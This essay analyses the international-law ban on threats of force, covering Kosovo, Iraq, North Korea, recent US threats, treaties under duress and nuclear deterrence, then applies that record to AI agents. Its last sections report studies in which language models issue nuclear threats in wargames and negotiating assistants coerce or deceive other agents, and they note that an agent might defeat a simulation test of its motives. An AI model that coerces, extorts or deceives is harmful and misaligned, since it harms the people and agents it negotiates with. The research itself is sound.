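In 1998 and 1999 NATO threatened force against Yugoslavia to stop its repression in Kosovo, a province with an ethnic Albanian majority. On 23 September 1998 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1199, which made demands of Yugoslavia but did not authorise force. NATO issued a warning the next day, and on 13 October it ordered air strikes to begin in 96 hours unless Yugoslavia complied. Yugoslavia gave way, and on 15 and 16 October it signed agreements that allowed NATO aircraft to monitor Kosovo from the air and international observers to work on the ground.

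Yugoslavia called NATO's ultimatum an "open and clear threat of aggression". Russia wanted NATO to cancel its order, and China said the threats violated the Charter. But on 24 October the Council endorsed both agreements in resolution 1203. The American delegate said "a credible threat of force was key" to obtaining them.

Yugoslav forces later returned to Kosovo, and NATO kept its order for air strikes in place. In February 1999 Western governments presented the Rambouillet accords, a draft settlement that would have given Kosovo self-government. Yugoslavia refused to sign, and on 24 March NATO began a bombing campaign that lasted 78 days. On 10 June, after Yugoslavia had agreed to withdraw, the Council adopted resolution 1244, which set up an international administration in Kosovo and required it to take "full account" of the Rambouillet accords in promoting self-government.

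Kleczkowska argues that the Security Council, in resolution 1244, implicitly confirmed the legality of accords that NATO had tried to impose by threats. She calls its failure to condemn such threats "an ignominious failure to fulfil its role". Her argument reads too much into the resolution. According to Roscini, China chose not to veto it because Yugoslavia had consented to the final terms. China had not changed its mind about NATO's threats. The Council can use the result of a threat without approving of the threat, but doing so still shows other governments that threats can work.

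Kleczkowska argues that NATO's members treated the threats and the bombing differently. Several of them offered legal arguments for the bombing, such as the need to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe, but she found no state that tried to justify the threats legally. NATO's secretary-general did claim "legitimate grounds" to threaten force and referred to resolution 1199, but this was at best a partial legal argument because the resolution had not authorised force.

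The Council benefited from threats again in 2002. The United States and Britain were threatening to attack Iraq over the chemical, biological and nuclear weapons they believed it had. In November the Council adopted resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a last chance to disarm and sent inspectors back, but did not mention those threats. A British delegate later told the Council that backing diplomacy with a credible threat of force was "doing what the United Nations Charter requires of us". Arab governments and the Non-Aligned Movement condemned the threats.

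Two legal scholars, François Dubuisson and Anne Lagerwall, argue that the Security Council itself threatened force in resolution 1441 when it warned Iraq of "serious consequences". In their view, the United States and Britain could lawfully have repeated a threat of collective action, but they threatened to act on their own instead. Kleczkowska finds no evidence in the resolution or the statements before it that the Council meant to threaten or authorise force. Another lawyer, Nigel White, suggests that the Council rejected the American and British threat when it declined to authorise the 2003 invasion. That is possible, but even governments that opposed the war had been content with inspections that Iraq accepted under threat of attack.

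### The United States and North Korea, 2017 and 2018

In January 2016 North Korea announced that it had tested a hydrogen bomb. The Council responded with sanctions, and North Korea continued to develop warheads and longer-range missiles. In August 2017, after new sanctions, it promised "physical action" carried out "mercilessly". President Trump answered that further threats would be met with "fire and fury like the world has never seen". The two governments went on threatening each other until the spring of 2018.

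During those months the Council adopted two more resolutions tightening the sanctions. The sanctions were a response to North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, so they were not an exception to Stürchler's 2007 finding. According to Kleczkowska, the Council did not mention the ban on threats, and neither government claimed that the other had violated Article 2(4).

North Korea had complained to the Security Council in October 2006 about alleged American nuclear threats and large military exercises near the Korean peninsula, so it knew how to make that accusation. By 2017, however, both governments were openly making threats, and either would have invited the same charge by citing Article 2(4). Both also wanted their threats to be believed, so neither had much reason to discuss whether such threats were lawful. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they thought the ban had lapsed,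 but it does show that the ban was of little practical use to them.

### Panama, Greenland, Venezuela and Iran

In January 2025 President-elect Trump declined to rule out using force to gain control of the Panama Canal or Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. After he said in his inaugural address that the United States would take back the canal, Panama wrote to the UN Secretary-General, citing the Charter's ban on threats. It wanted the matter referred to the Security Council but did not request a meeting.

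Trump renewed his demand for Greenland in January 2026, and the White House said using the military was always an option. The leaders of seven European countries, including Denmark, replied that Greenland belonged to its people and appealed to the Charter's principles of sovereignty and territorial integrity. Later that month Trump said he would not use force. Denmark had a seat on the Security Council at the time but relied mainly on its allies and direct talks with Washington.

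By the autumn of 2025 the United States had assembled warships in the Caribbean and was attacking boats that it accused of carrying drugs. Venezuela asked for a Security Council meeting, and the Council discussed the situation on 10 October but took no action. On 3 January 2026 American forces struck Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Council met again two days later, without adopting a resolution.

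Trump also warned Iran in January 2026 that the United States would intervene if the authorities killed peaceful protesters. Iran complained to the UN, but the Council took no decision against the threat before the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. The American veto made a binding response unrealistic in all four disputes. In Venezuela and Iran, the attacks drew attention away from the earlier threats.

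### Treaties signed under threat

A threat can also have legal consequences without any action by the Council. Under Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the Charter's principles. The victim cannot make the treaty valid by accepting it later because, as Roscini explains, the stronger state could extract that acceptance with another threat.

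A treaty concluded under threat of force is void. When governments drafted this rule, they worried that states would use it to escape inconvenient treaties. Britain wanted an objective procedure for deciding whether a threat had produced a treaty, and Canada feared that a state might be "judge and jury in its own claim". The ICJ has since set a demanding standard of proof. In 1973 it accepted the rule but rejected Iceland's claim to have made a 1961 fisheries agreement with Britain under duress, because Iceland had not produced enough evidence.

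For a treaty to be void, the threat must also be unlawful. In September 1994 Haiti's military-backed government agreed to let the elected president return while the United States was threatening to invade. Roscini argues that the agreement was valid because the Council had already authorised force to restore the president. The threat must also be the reason for the treaty. Iraq signed a memorandum on weapons inspections with the UN in February 1998 under American and British threats, but its deputy prime minister attributed the agreement to the Secretary-General's diplomacy.

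Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids treaties obtained by unlawful force or threats, which can make a peace settlement insecure. Kleczkowska writes that the Rambouillet accords on Kosovo would have been void if Yugoslavia had signed them, leaving the settlement open to challenge at any moment. Only Yugoslavia could have brought that challenge, because the Convention requires the victim to start the procedure. Roscini considers the Kumanovo agreement of June 1999, under which Yugoslav forces left Kosovo, void because NATO obtained it by unlawful force and threats. Yet when Yugoslavia invoked Article 52 before the ICJ, it complained only about the attempt to make it sign at Rambouillet, and the Court never ruled on the complaint.

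A weak state may also be too frightened to start the procedure. Dinstein would therefore allow any competent court or other body to recognise such a treaty as void, even if the victim has not asked. This would help with the treaty's legal status but would not make a stronger state give back what it had gained. The principle's clearest success concerns a treaty older than the Charter, the Munich Agreement of 1938, which Hitler obtained by threatening force. West Germany and Czechoslovakia declared it void in 1973, after Germany had already lost the war and the territory it gained under the agreement.

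States also have a duty not to recognise territory that another state has acquired by an unlawful threat. Kleczkowska knows of no case since the Second World War in which that duty applied to a threat alone. The ban may have discouraged such acquisitions, or states that wanted territory may usually have had to fight for it.

### Damages and self-help

A state that makes an unlawful threat has to stop, and may have to promise not to repeat it. It also owes compensation for any damage the threat causes. Roscini gives the example of an economic crisis caused by frightened tourists staying away. To obtain compensation, the injured state needs a court with jurisdiction and proof of its loss, as the tribunal's rejection of Guyana's claim shows.

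The target may also respond on its own by recalling its ambassador, restricting trade or suspending some agreements with the state that threatened it. Many governments arrange help in advance through alliances. In a 1981 protocol, the members of the Economic Community of West African States agreed to treat an armed threat against one of them as a threat against them all.

Such measures can be quicker than a complaint to the Council, but they favour states with money or powerful allies. They can also make the danger worse. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbade it to build nuclear weapons, citing what it called a threat from a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea. It suspended the decision, then revived it in 2003, claiming that the United States was threatening it with a blockade and a preventive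 nuclear attack.

### Why threatening war is not an international crime

No international court can imprison a leader merely for threatening another country. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal found that "the threat of war" was an integral part of Nazi policy, but it treated Germany's threats against Austria and Czechoslovakia as evidence of a plan to wage aggressive war. The Tokyo tribunal took the same approach to Japan's threats against French Indochina. Later, an American tribunal in Germany held that the invasion of Austria was a crime against peace even though Austria had not resisted. The crime was still the invasion rather than the threats that preceded it.

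The International Law Commission tried to fill this gap but dropped the crime of threatening aggression from its draft code as too vague. Roscini cites objections on that ground from Australia, Britain, Paraguay, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. Britain and the United States had nuclear weapons, and Australia and Turkey relied on American protection, so an interest in deterrence may have influenced them. That interest does not explain the objections from Paraguay and Switzerland, and vagueness was a reasonable concern, because a judge can tell whether an army has crossed a border much more easily than whether a speech gave a neighbour "good reason" to expect an attack, as the 1991 draft required.

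The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, adopted in 1998, gave the Court jurisdiction over aggression but left the definition for later. Roscini wrote in 2007 that governments seemed reluctant to include threats, and the definition they adopted in 2010 leaves them out. It covers leaders who plan, prepare, start or carry out an act of aggression, which requires the use of armed force, so a leader who obtains a concession by threats alone does not commit the crime.

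Roscini found only two countries, Austria and Iraq, whose national law made it a crime to threaten a foreign state with force. The Iraqi law dates from 1958 and covers threats to use the army against other Arab countries. The tribunal that tried Saddam Hussein had the power to apply it, but sentenced him to death for killings in the Iraqi town of Dujail.

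## How can the ban and nuclear deterrence exist side by side?

Most lawyers think the ban on threats still binds every UN member, but they disagree about how decades of unpunished threats have affected it. A rule that governments often break and hardly ever enforce may have stopped being law. If that had happened to the ban, it could not conflict with nuclear deterrence.

### Is the ban still law?

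In her 2023 article, Kleczkowska considers whether the ban is a case of non-application, meaning that states never use a rule or find it relevant. She rejects this because governments do invoke the ban, especially when they are the target. In October 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Britain told the Security Council that the Soviet Union had "resorted to the threat of force", contrary to Article 2 of the Charter. In September 2002, Georgia complained of an "undisguised threat of force" by Vladimir Putin over the Pankisi Gorge, a Georgian valley where Russia said Chechen fighters were sheltering. Other states sometimes object on the target's behalf, as Belarus did in 1999 over the threats against Yugoslavia. These complaints refute non-application, as even one sincere complaint would, but they do not show that states apply the ban consistently.

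Desuetude, the lapse of a legal rule through long disuse, is a more serious possibility. Lawyers define it in several ways, and Kleczkowska argues that the ban survives under all of them. One definition requires all the parties to a treaty to agree to end it, which UN members have never done. Another requires a newer customary rule to replace the treaty. That rule would have to permit threats, and she finds no state that has claimed such a rule exists. The traditional definition requires long disuse and a shared belief that the treaty has expired, but governments keep affirming that the ban is binding.

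She also cites the lawyer Marcelo Kohen, who doubts that international law recognises desuetude, because the passage of time alone does not end a treaty. As an illustration, she mentions a French government list of treaties that goes back to a 1304 boundary settlement with Majorca. A treaty's presence on the list is poor evidence that anyone still feels bound by it, but her argument does not depend on this example.

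Kleczkowska tentatively suggests that states are engaged in silent contestation of the ban. States contest a rule when they disagree about what it means or when it applies, and they do so silently when only their conduct reveals the disagreement. Governments that praise the ban in general debates and then threaten force without offering a legal reason may be doing this. But they may also simply be breaking the rule, and Kleczkowska concedes that one would have to know their intentions to tell the difference. If states are contesting the ban, their practice may eventually loosen the Charter's meaning or produce a more permissive customary rule, but if they are only breaking it, its legal status will probably stay the same.

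When states make threats that conflict with the ban, it is safer to assume that they are breaking the rule than that the rule has loosened. A government that wants a looser rule can argue for one at the UN, but Roscini found that no state had ever claimed that the ban on threats had been abolished or changed.

### Is it also customary law?

In her book, Kleczkowska argues that the ban binds UN members as treaty law but has not become customary law, because governments do not behave as if the law forbade threats. Many governments have praised other states' threats. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, Spain, Bulgaria, Macedonia and Colombia told the Security Council that the threat of force was putting useful pressure on Saddam Hussein's government.

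She also thinks governments typically give legal reasons for using force but not for threatening it, as she found in the case of Kosovo. A state that offers a legal reason, even a bad one, implies that it accepts the rule. A state accused of making a threat usually just denies it. In 1957 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, spoke of "grave consequences" for Turkey over its policy towards Syria, but insisted that Soviet statements were "not threats" but "a warning". When Nicaragua accused Colombia of threatening it at sea, Colombia told the International Court of Justice in 2015 that treating "routine political statements" as Charter violations would leave the Court's docket "bloated with trivialities".

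States have made and approved many threats of force, but Kleczkowska does not conclude that custom permits them. States have never denied that the ban binds them, so they lack the belief needed for a customary rule allowing threats.

Roscini thinks the ban is customary law. He lists ten states that have said so, including China, France, Iran and the United States, though some were referring to the bans on threats and on force together. Many later treaties also contain the ban, including the founding treaties of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, two alliances that went on to rely on nuclear threats against each other.

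The 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States supports Roscini. The Court decided that case under customary law and treated the whole principle in Article 2(4) as customary. Roscini notes that the Court treated the principle as customary again in its 2004 opinion on the wall Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory. But the Court did not examine how states behave when they threaten force rather than use it, and Kleczkowska is right that this practice needs separate study.

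Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks, however. She quotes Croatia, Sweden, Tunisia, Senegal and the Czech Republic as supporters of threats against Serbia, but they were speaking in February 1994, during the Bosnian war, about NATO's threat of air strikes around Sarajevo. The Security Council had authorised air power in June 1993 to support UN peacekeepers in Bosnia's "safe areas", including Sarajevo, so these governments may well have thought the threat lawful. Governments also justify threats in legal terms more often than she suggests. She herself quotes Madeleine Albright telling the Council in October 1994 that the United States would act against Iraq under Article 51 and the Council's resolutions.

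Denying that a statement is a threat can be a sign that the rule matters. Gromyko would have had no reason to call his statement a warning unless a threat would have been objectionable, though the objection could have been political rather than legal. On balance, the Court's view is the better guide to the present law. The dispute makes little difference to deterrence, because the Charter binds all nine nuclear-armed states anyway.

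The ban is probably not a peremptory norm, because a minority of governments have defended threats made to enforce international obligations, as Roscini notes. He says threats of outright aggression, such as a threat to annex territory, may be an exception, since no state defends such threats.

### Franck and Henkin on the death of Article 2(4)

In the middle of the Cold War, American lawyers were already arguing about whether Article 2(4) had any legal effect. In *Who Killed Article 2(4)* (1970), Thomas Franck discussed conflicts including the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965 and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Each superpower claimed a right to police its own region. President Johnson said that the American aim was to "help prevent another Communist state in this hemisphere". Gromyko made a standing threat when he told the General Assembly that the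 Soviet Union would "neither tolerate nor allow" an attempt to detach a country from the socialist bloc. Franck concluded that national self-interest, particularly that of the superpowers, had usually prevailed over treaty obligations.

Louis Henkin replied in 1971 that it was too early to declare the article dead. He agreed that violations had badly weakened it, but thought it had been a real norm of behaviour and had deterred some violations.

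Franck's list of wars that broke out despite the Charter shows that the rule often failed, but not that it never worked. Henkin's claim is plausible but very hard to prove, because nobody can list the wars that governments decided against because of the Charter. Franck later became more generous to the Charter, writing in *The Jus ad Bellum in the age of weapons of mass destruction* that critics had exaggerated its failures and discounted its successes, though he still thought its flaws had become life-threatening. The question comes up again after each major invasion, and *Article 2(4) and Authoritarian International Law* (2022) revisited it after Russia's attack on Ukraine.

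Henkin and Franck were concerned mainly with the use of force. It is even harder to tell whether the ban on threats has worked, because many threats go unreported and a threat that a government decides not to make may leave no trace. A rule can be legally valid and still have little influence, so Henkin could be right about the law and Franck about its effect.

### Five explanations

If the ban is still law, something else must explain why deterrence has lasted beside it. One possibility is that some deterrents satisfy the Court's linkage rule and so do not conflict with the ban. Nearly all nuclear-armed states say their weapons are for defence, which fits this explanation.

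But self-defence covers much less than these states threaten. In a January 2006 speech described by Roscini, President Jacques Chirac said France might use nuclear weapons against states that sponsored terrorist attacks on French interests. He also counted "strategic supplies" among the vital interests the weapons protected, and these could be cut off without an armed attack. Self-defence can therefore reconcile the ban with a narrow form of deterrence, but it does not explain why broader forms have met so little resistance.

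Another explanation is that nuclear doctrines are too general to count as threats of force. This gives a government's lawyers an argument, but it probably does little to explain why other governments stay quiet. It has some support, because governments usually protest about a particular speech, deployment or exercise. But other states can still see a threat in general wording. Nauru and Malaysia attacked deterrence itself before the Court in 1995. Chirac named no country in his speech, yet he spoke of a "credible threat" of nuclear use that "permanently hangs over those leaders who harbour hostile intentions against us".

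The veto better explains the lack of punishment, since it lets the Security Council's five permanent members protect themselves and their allies. They agreed on it before any of them had a nuclear arsenal, but it now lets them block punishment for their nuclear threats.

The veto cannot be the whole explanation, because India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not have one. The Council punished North Korea for its weapons programmes in 2017 but did not invoke the ban on threats. The Council also does little about conventional threats between small states, where the permanent members have less at stake. And a veto only blocks a Council decision, without making the threat lawful.

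Many governments also value threats as a substitute for war. According to Kleczkowska's summary, *Regulating Resort to Force* (Waxman, 2013) describes threats as, to some extent, a regular feature of diplomacy and a deterrent needed for stability. Sadurska, who called a threat "an economical guarantee against open violence", thought states saw nuclear deterrence as compatible with the UN's purposes as long as it discouraged aggression.

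The Syrian crisis of 2013 shows why the idea appeals to governments. After a chemical attack near Damascus, the United States threatened air strikes. Syria then agreed to give up its chemical weapons, and the United States did not strike. Catherine Ashton, the European Union's foreign policy chief, told the European Parliament that some members would consider the threat the most important reason for the diplomatic opening. Kleczkowska points out that Ashton did not condemn the threat. But the success was incomplete, because Syria's government used chemical weapons again and the United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017.

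Threats can also lead to the war they are meant to prevent, as they did in Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003. The harm would be much greater if a nuclear threat failed and had to be carried out. The belief that threats prevent wars helps explain why states tolerate them, but not why the same states keep a rule against them.

States may keep the rule because it is useful to them and burdens them little when nobody presses for compliance. A government can invoke the ban when it is the target of a threat and ignore it at other times. In 1998 China told the Security Council that it opposed "the use or the threat of use of force in international relations". In 2005 it passed its law threatening force over Taiwan, which it regards as an internal matter outside the ban. The United States described the ban as customary law in its pleadings against Nicaragua, yet Waxman, quoted by Kleczkowska, wrote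 in 2018 that the country "wields threats of force and war all the time".

A nuclear-armed state that pressed for strict enforcement of the ban would invite the same scrutiny of its own doctrine. Abolishing the ban would also be unattractive, because the state's rivals could then threaten force openly. It would be difficult as well, since amending the Charter requires the support of two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

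If this explanation is right, the states that press hardest for a ban on nuclear threats should be those with the least to lose from it. The TPNW's membership roughly fits this, since no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined. But the explanation is weak because it fits almost anything a government does. It can count invoking the ban as using the rule and silence as protecting the government's own freedom of action. Records of the legal advice that governments received before making threats would be a better test than their public speeches.

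The veto and this shared interest in leaving the ban alone probably explain most of the coexistence. The right of self-defence also gives it a partial legal basis. Without that basis, nuclear-armed states would find it harder to support the ban in public.

### Does the ban change what states do?

The ban has clearly affected how governments talk, as Gromyko's choice of "warning" suggests. It is much harder to tell whether the ban has stopped them from making threats. Political scientists have collected data on threats between states, but they did so to study whether threats work, not whether the law restrains them.

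In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Sechser (2011) introduced a dataset of attempts to compel another state by threatening military force. Sechser built it because earlier researchers had studied deterrence much more than compellence, although scholars think the two work differently.

In *Standoffs*, a chapter of a book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 200 explicit compellent threats and found that nuclear-armed states were no more successful than others, even when they had nuclear superiority over their opponents. Sechser and Fuhrmann explain this partly by the weak credibility of such threats. A state that makes a demand is seldom fighting for its own survival, so its opponent has good reason to doubt that it would accept the enormous consequences of using a nuclear weapon. Nuclear weapons are also a poor means of seizing disputed territory,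 since they are better suited to destroying it than capturing it.

Downes and Glaser are somewhat less sceptical in *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), finding that nuclear compellence succeeds in about 30 per cent of cases. They expect a large advantage in the ability to inflict nuclear damage to help when the two sides' nuclear capabilities did not figure in the decision to start the crisis. The 30 per cent success rate does not necessarily contradict Sechser and Fuhrmann, because judging what nuclear weapons contribute also requires knowing how often similar threats succeed without them.

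These findings suggest another reason the ban and deterrence can coexist. Article 2(4) most clearly forbids threats meant to extract a concession, such as territory. If nuclear weapons add little to such threats, nuclear-armed states give up little by accepting that the threats are illegal. They can still make the defensive threats that matter most to them, which are also the easiest to justify in law. But governments may not share the scholars' view, and Putin's nuclear threats in support of the invasion of Ukraine suggest that he expected them to be useful.

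The data cannot show how much of any restraint comes from the ban and how much from deterrence. Sechser's dataset starts in 1918 and so covers years before and after the Charter, but the Charter came into force only eleven weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. If states made fewer or different threats afterwards, the cause could be the ban, nuclear weapons or another change around that time, such as the new American and Soviet alliances. There is also no good comparison group, because nearly every state joined the UN.

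A list of compellent threats also leaves out the inaction that both the ban and deterrence are supposed to produce. If a government drops a planned threat because its lawyers object or because the target has nuclear weapons, the threat never enters the dataset. Lebow and Stein (1990) identified a similar problem in two prominent studies of deterrence. Successful deterrence is hard to identify because researchers have to infer whether the other side ever intended to attack.

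The success rate of threats is also a poor measure of the law's influence, because it shows how often targets give in, while the ban is meant to stop threats from being made. The ban could also distort the count of threats if it leads governments to replace explicit threats with hints. A dataset limited to explicit threats would then show a decline, even though targets might be under as much pressure as before.

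Researchers could reduce the problem by looking only at disputes in which neither side had nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. If threats became rarer in those disputes after 1945, nuclear deterrence would be an unlikely cause. But many of the states involved became independent only after the Charter was in force, so they have no earlier record for comparison.

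## What does the record imply for banning threats among AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting and by dealing with people or other systems. Some researchers expect capable agents to make unusually credible threats. A government can still back down if carrying out its threat would hurt it too, and its target knows this. An agent might be able to prove that it won't back down, for example by handing the decision to a program it cannot change. It could then extort concessions from other agents or people, which raises the question of whether a rule like Article 2(4) could prevent this.

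### Why anyone would want a ban

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats threats as a side effect of the ability to make binding commitments, which would help agents that do not trust each other to cooperate. A discussion attached to the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda on conflict and AI includes an example from war, in which a state that expects to lose power may attack early because its rising rival cannot credibly promise to keep a peaceful settlement. A binding commitment could prevent that war, but the ability to make one would also make threats credible, and so make extortion and brinkmanship easier. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also warns of a "commitment race" among parties whose commitments may be incompatible.

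*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes how such commitments might work. An AI could deploy a subordinate agent bound to instructions that others can audit. Two AIs could then each promise to cooperate only if the other had made the same promise. They could also lock in incompatible demands, after which neither could give way.

The Center on Long-Term Risk works to reduce the risk of suffering on an enormous scale. In the preface to its agenda, it says that threats by powerful AI agents, or by people using AI, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. It cites the Cold War as evidence that threats can endanger civilisation.

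The fullest argument for preventing threats is in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay on whether people with different values could reach a very good future by trading. In its example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not Bob complies, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

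Forethought argues that even rare threats could do great damage if someone carries them out. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good things or take fewer resources to produce. Spending a small share of the world's resources on carrying out threats could then cancel most of the good done with the rest. People with the best values might also be the least willing to threaten, and so lose much of what they own to extortion. Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires sacrifices, but doubts that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that the system would be stable.

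One answer to that doubt is an enforcer with a narrow mandate, a human or artificial body that can impose a small set of rules on everyone else but has no other authority. A ban on threats is a natural choice for one of those rules, since parties who disagree about almost everything may all prefer not to be extorted. The UN Charter is the nearest precedent, because nearly every state has accepted its ban and a small council has the power to enforce it.

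### Do AI models make threats?

Language models make threats when a task invites them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. Each model faced each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The two did not have to match, so a player could bluff. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

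At least one side made nuclear signals in every game, but the signals seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included strikes as well as threats. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. The few threats that worked came from players that had already shown they would follow through. This is discouraging because it gives an agent that wants to be believed a reason to carry out some of its threats.

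The game's design may have made the models less likely to make concessions. Its profiles gave one of the leaders a risk-tolerant style, and every game ended with a winner, so a small concession may have offered a losing player little. Behaviour also varied with the scenario. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and all of its games with one.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise governments in 151 scenarios written by specialists. They varied the country and wording and gave each model every version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8 to 22 per cent of answers recommended a nuclear threat, but under 2 per cent recommended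 nuclear use. The models therefore treated threats as far more acceptable than use, although the Charter bans both in the same sentence. However, some of the threats may have been defensive, and the study had no human answers for comparison.

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a more ordinary setting, in which two AI assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. The researchers told one assistant to coerce the other and gave it tools for imposing costs. They tested six models as the attacker and three as the target, with 100 runs for each pairing. The attacker got its preferred time in 53.5 per cent of runs, compared with 2.7 per cent when it was told to negotiate fairly. But 44.7 per cent of the coercive negotiations ended without a meeting, which was worse for both sides than a compromise and cancelled most of the gain. The researchers stopped these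 conversations after eight turns instead of twelve, so the true share of failures may be lower.

The experiment measured the effect of an instruction to coerce, not of threats themselves, since some attackers refused to threaten and instead held out for their preferred time. Across all the settings that Smith and colleagues studied, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made threats in 4 of 2,240 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 17 of 2,221. Every threat was of a negative review or report. Where one agent needed another's approval, coercion had smaller and less consistent effects than deception. In Payne's study, Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model from the same developer, threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 64 per cent of its games. Changes in training may explain the difference, but playing a president in a crisis is also a very different task from booking a meeting.

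Deception worked better than coercion in the scheduling game too. Attackers instructed to deceive got their preferred time in 69.7 per cent of runs, and only 13.4 per cent ended without a meeting. If a ban covered threats but not lies, an agent intent on getting its way might lie more.

### Threats to sabotage AI projects

Some proposals would have states threaten each other to control AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no major power would tolerate a rival's attempt to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), because the rival might lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else. They expect states to deter such projects by threatening sabotage, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

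Their ladder of responses begins with espionage and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training, then rises to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, physical attacks on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. But they want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, because deterrence depends on it. A state that followed their advice could therefore hardly deny making a threat.

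Whether this would be a threat of force depends on the step of the ladder. Bombing a data centre is a use of force. Under the linkage rule, threatening to bomb it is lawful only if the bombing would be lawful, and self-defence requires an armed attack. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen wrote that China's AI development was extremely unlikely to count as an actual or imminent armed attack on the United States. On that view, a threat to bomb a rival's data centre because of its research breaks Article 2(4). Such a threat is harder to defend than nuclear deterrence, which is at least presented as a response to an attack.

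Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a rival's superintelligence would endanger a state's survival, and that the ICJ declined in 1996 to rule on such cases. But the Court was discussing extreme cases of self-defence, and a danger that may arise from research is not yet an attack. A closer precedent is Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor, after which Israel threatened to bomb more nuclear sites and the General Assembly condemned it for the threat.

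Corn and Talbot Jensen think most cyber sabotage would probably fall below the threshold of force, so a threat to carry it out would not violate Article 2(4). The threat might still be unlawful intervention if it was meant to coerce a state on matters the state has the right to decide for itself. A cyberattack that wrecked a power station would be much closer to force.

The legal position could therefore get worse as data centres become better protected. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Those are also the threats that Article 2(4) most clearly forbids.

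A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would put a threat of force in writing. Its notes on Article XII allow "Protective Actions" against states that try to build superintelligence, including narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. The drafters were explicit because they think clarity makes deterrence more effective and can help prevent misuse. Force does not break Article 2(4) if the affected state consents to it, so a party that attacked another party could argue that the target had consented in advance by joining the treaty. That argument would not cover a state that refused to join, which might be the state that most needed deterring. The Security Council could authorise force against such a state, but the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, could veto it.

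By late 2026 people were openly discussing attacks on data centres. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an American proposal to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres. The proposal came from a private citizen, so it was not a threat by a state, but a senior official's warning can be one. In an interview that CNN broadcast on 30 November, Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said that if the United States restarted its war with Iran, "we will also target artificial intelligence data centers". *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the threat concerned American economic targets in the region.

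Rezaei's threat was conditional on an attack on Iran, so it is easier to defend than a threat to bomb a laboratory for its research. But he also predicted a collapse of the American capital market, and destroying civilian property to cause one would be hard to justify as necessary to stop an attack. Many of the targets would also be on the territory of other states.

### Which acts would a ban cover?

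The works on AI agents described above do not base their proposals on the Charter's record. Except where a source is cited, the comparison from here on, including the worked example, is an inference from that record and the experiments.

The Charter could ban threats of force in a few words because it banned force in the same sentence. An enforcer for AI agents would likewise have to list the forbidden acts before it could forbid threats to commit them. The list might include injuring people, destroying another agent's data and disabling its hardware. Threats to do any of these would be easy to classify.

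Many harmful threats involve acts that are normally allowed. Agents should be free to write honest reviews, but an agent that says "take my meeting time or I will give you a bad review" is closer to blackmail than one that says "accept this price or I will buy elsewhere", which is only bargaining. Many countries punish blackmail even when revealing the secret would be legal. A ban that covers only threats to commit forbidden acts would miss such cases.

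It would also miss Alice's threat if mistreating animals were legal. The enforcer could add animal cruelty to its list, but then it would be settling moral disputes and its mandate would no longer be narrow. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) suggests another test. It describes a threat as announcing a harmful action that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in taking. Under that test, Alice may not threaten cruelty, because she gains nothing from the cruelty itself. A farmer who already keeps animals in poor conditions could still ask Bob for money to improve those conditions.

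This test depends on motive, and when a government makes the threat, outsiders can only infer its motive. With an AI agent, they might be able to run a copy in a simulation where no one it could influence is watching, and see whether it still does the harmful thing. But an agent that could change its own goals might defeat the test by making itself want to cause the harm.

### Standing threats and inspectable agents

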